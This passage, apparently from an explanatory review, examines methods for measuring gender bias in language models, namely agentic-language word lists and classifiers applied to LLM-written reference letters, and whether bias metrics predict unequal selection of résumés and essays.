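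Differential error remains unresolved because nobody labelled the reviews by hand. It would matter for comparing cities because their average scores hardly differed. Santa Barbara ranked first for overall trust with the tool and seventh or eighth with the agent. Review length is one possible source of differential error. Hilman and Koltai combined trust and bias into a reputation score, and review length accounted for roughly 35% to 40% of the variation in the agent's version. Philadelphia's longer reviews raised its predicted score by about 0.02, and no city was more than 0.03 from the average. If longer reviews really are more credible, this effect is not an error, but it still reflects the length of a city's reviews.

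Hilman and Koltai think the agent is closer to the written definition of bias, and say only human coding could confirm this. That seems right. The complaint words are strong evidence against reading the tool's two-thirds figure as the share of prejudiced reviews, but they don't show that the agent found all the prejudice. The tool's overall bias score was at least two levels above the agent's in 38% to 41% of reviews, and the reverse happened in under 1%. Having people label a few hundred reviews, split between those two sets, would be a good start.

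### Are women described with less agency?

Agentic language presents someone as leading, achieving or deciding, and communal language presents them as helping or caring. Researchers have used both word lists and classifiers to test whether language models describe women as less agentic than men.

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, began with 120 reference letters by ChatGPT, half for Kelly and half for Joseph, across five ages and 12 occupations. They counted words from short lists of 10 agentic and 12 communal entries. The odds of an agentic word were higher in Joseph's letters (odds ratio 1.18), and the odds of a communal word were lower (0.91), but they gave no confidence intervals for these ratios. The agentic entry "force" would match a letter calling an actress "a true force to be reckoned with". The communal entry "tact" would match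 "contact" in the closing line of a letter if the program searched for parts of words.

In a larger set of letters, based on biographies with the names and genders changed, a classifier trained for the task labeled each sentence as agentic or communal. The letters for men had a significantly higher share of agentic sentences than the letters for women, with a t statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) of 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca, an open model. With 6,028 ChatGPT letters, a t statistic of 10.47 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.27 standard deviations.

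Wan and Chang (2024) followed this with the Language Agency Bias Evaluation in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help*. They had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from biographies into agentic and communal versions, and had people check the labels. They also trained a new classifier and compared several methods on 373 test sentences.

| Instrument | Accuracy on the 373 sentences | Result for ChatGPT reference letters |
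|---|---|---|
| Word lists, 2023 | Not tested | Men more agentic (odds ratio 1.18) |
| Word matching, 2024 | 46.7% | None reported |
| Classifier, 2023 | 66.5% | Men more agentic (t = 10.47) |
| Classifier, 2024 | 91.7% | Men more agentic (t = 6.28) |

Wan and Chang report an accuracy of 46.65% for word matching, which is exactly what a method would score by calling every sentence communal, since 174 of the 373 sentences were. The other published accuracy figures for word matching also fit this explanation. The method probably found few matches and fell back on a default. The result shows that this version of word matching was useless for single sentences, but not that every agency list is. This version also seems to differ from the 2023 one, because it found no communal words in a sentence about "helping developers", although "help" is on the 2023 list.

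The new classifier would probably score below 91.7% on real letters. The test sentences came from the same source as its training data, and Wan and Chang had removed the neutral ones. Real letters contain many neutral sentences, such as those giving someone's dates of employment, and the classifier must label each one agentic or communal.

Wan and Chang rescored the 2023 letters and classified 57.5% of sentences about men and 55.2% of those about women as agentic. They report a difference of 4.64 because they subtract the communal share from the agentic share, which doubles the 2.3-point gap. If they used all 6,028 letters, the new t statistic corresponds to a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for the old classifier. The larger difference from the old classifier is suspicious, because a less accurate classifier with equal error rates for both groups should find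 a smaller one. Part of the 2023 result may therefore have come from error rates that differed between men and women, though the two classifiers may also have learned slightly different ideas of agency.

The measures show gaps in the same direction in all the available results. The 2024 classifier also found more agentic language for men in biographies, professor reviews and reference letters by each of three models (ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3), with gaps of 3 to 6 points in the share of agentic sentences. The classifier does not always favour men, since it found more agentic language for women in professor reviews (43.4% against 40.8%) when the prompt asked ChatGPT to avoid agency bias. It also had little reason to associate "she" with either label, because each original sentence appeared in the training data in both an agentic and a communal version.

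But this is weaker evidence than it seems that a word list and a classifier agree, because the 2023 list and the classifiers scored different letters. Nobody has published the list's group difference for the 6,028 letters, though it would take minutes to calculate. The definitions also differ: the list counts words for assertiveness ("dominant", "outspoken"), while the people who checked the training data for the 2024 classifier used a definition of agentic language as "achievement-oriented". The direction of the difference is well supported for these models, mainly by the better classifier, but its size depends on the instrument.

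### Do bias metrics foresee unequal outcomes?

Even a real difference in scores may not change how people are treated. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) tested whether common metrics predict who gets selected when places are limited. Ten open models, with 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, scored résumés for four jobs and essays by English learners and native speakers. The names on the résumés signalled each candidate's gender and race. The researchers then simulated many rounds in which the highest-scoring candidates won the places, and compared each group's selection rate with that of a reference group (white men for the résumés).

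The usual metric, the difference between groups' average scores, can fail to reflect what happens at the top of a ranking. Suppose group A's candidates score 0.99, 0.60 and 0.60, and group B's all score 0.80. Group B has the higher average, but if there is only one place, group A's top candidate gets it.

| Metric | Résumés: correlation with selection gap | Essays: correlation with selection gap |
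|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The metrics in the two middle rows measure how far apart the groups' whole distributions of scores are. The last row is the metric Cyberey and colleagues recommend. It is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the candidate from group A, minus the share in which it prefers the candidate from group B.

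All four metrics predicted the selection gap fairly well for essays, but only the rank-based one did for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this is because the résumé scores were heavily skewed, with extreme outliers. The common metrics also tended to rank models with larger selection gaps as fairer, and their correlation with the gap was positive for some groups and negative for others.

When only qualified candidates were counted, the difference in averages correlated with the selection gap at −0.02 for résumés and 0.70 for essays. So, as with LLM judges, success on one task does not validate a metric for another.

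The rank-based metric succeeds partly because the simulation also selects candidates by rank. It still gives the wrong answer in the example with one place, where it favours group B because B's candidates win six of the nine pairs. If the number of places is known, simulating the selection directly is safer than using any summary metric.

These metrics summarise scores that a model gives to candidates, so the study does not show whether word counts or judges' ratings of a chatbot's letters predict anything. To find out whether having 2.3 points fewer agentic sentences in their letters makes women less likely to be hired, researchers would have to give matched letters to the people or models that choose between applicants and record whom they select.
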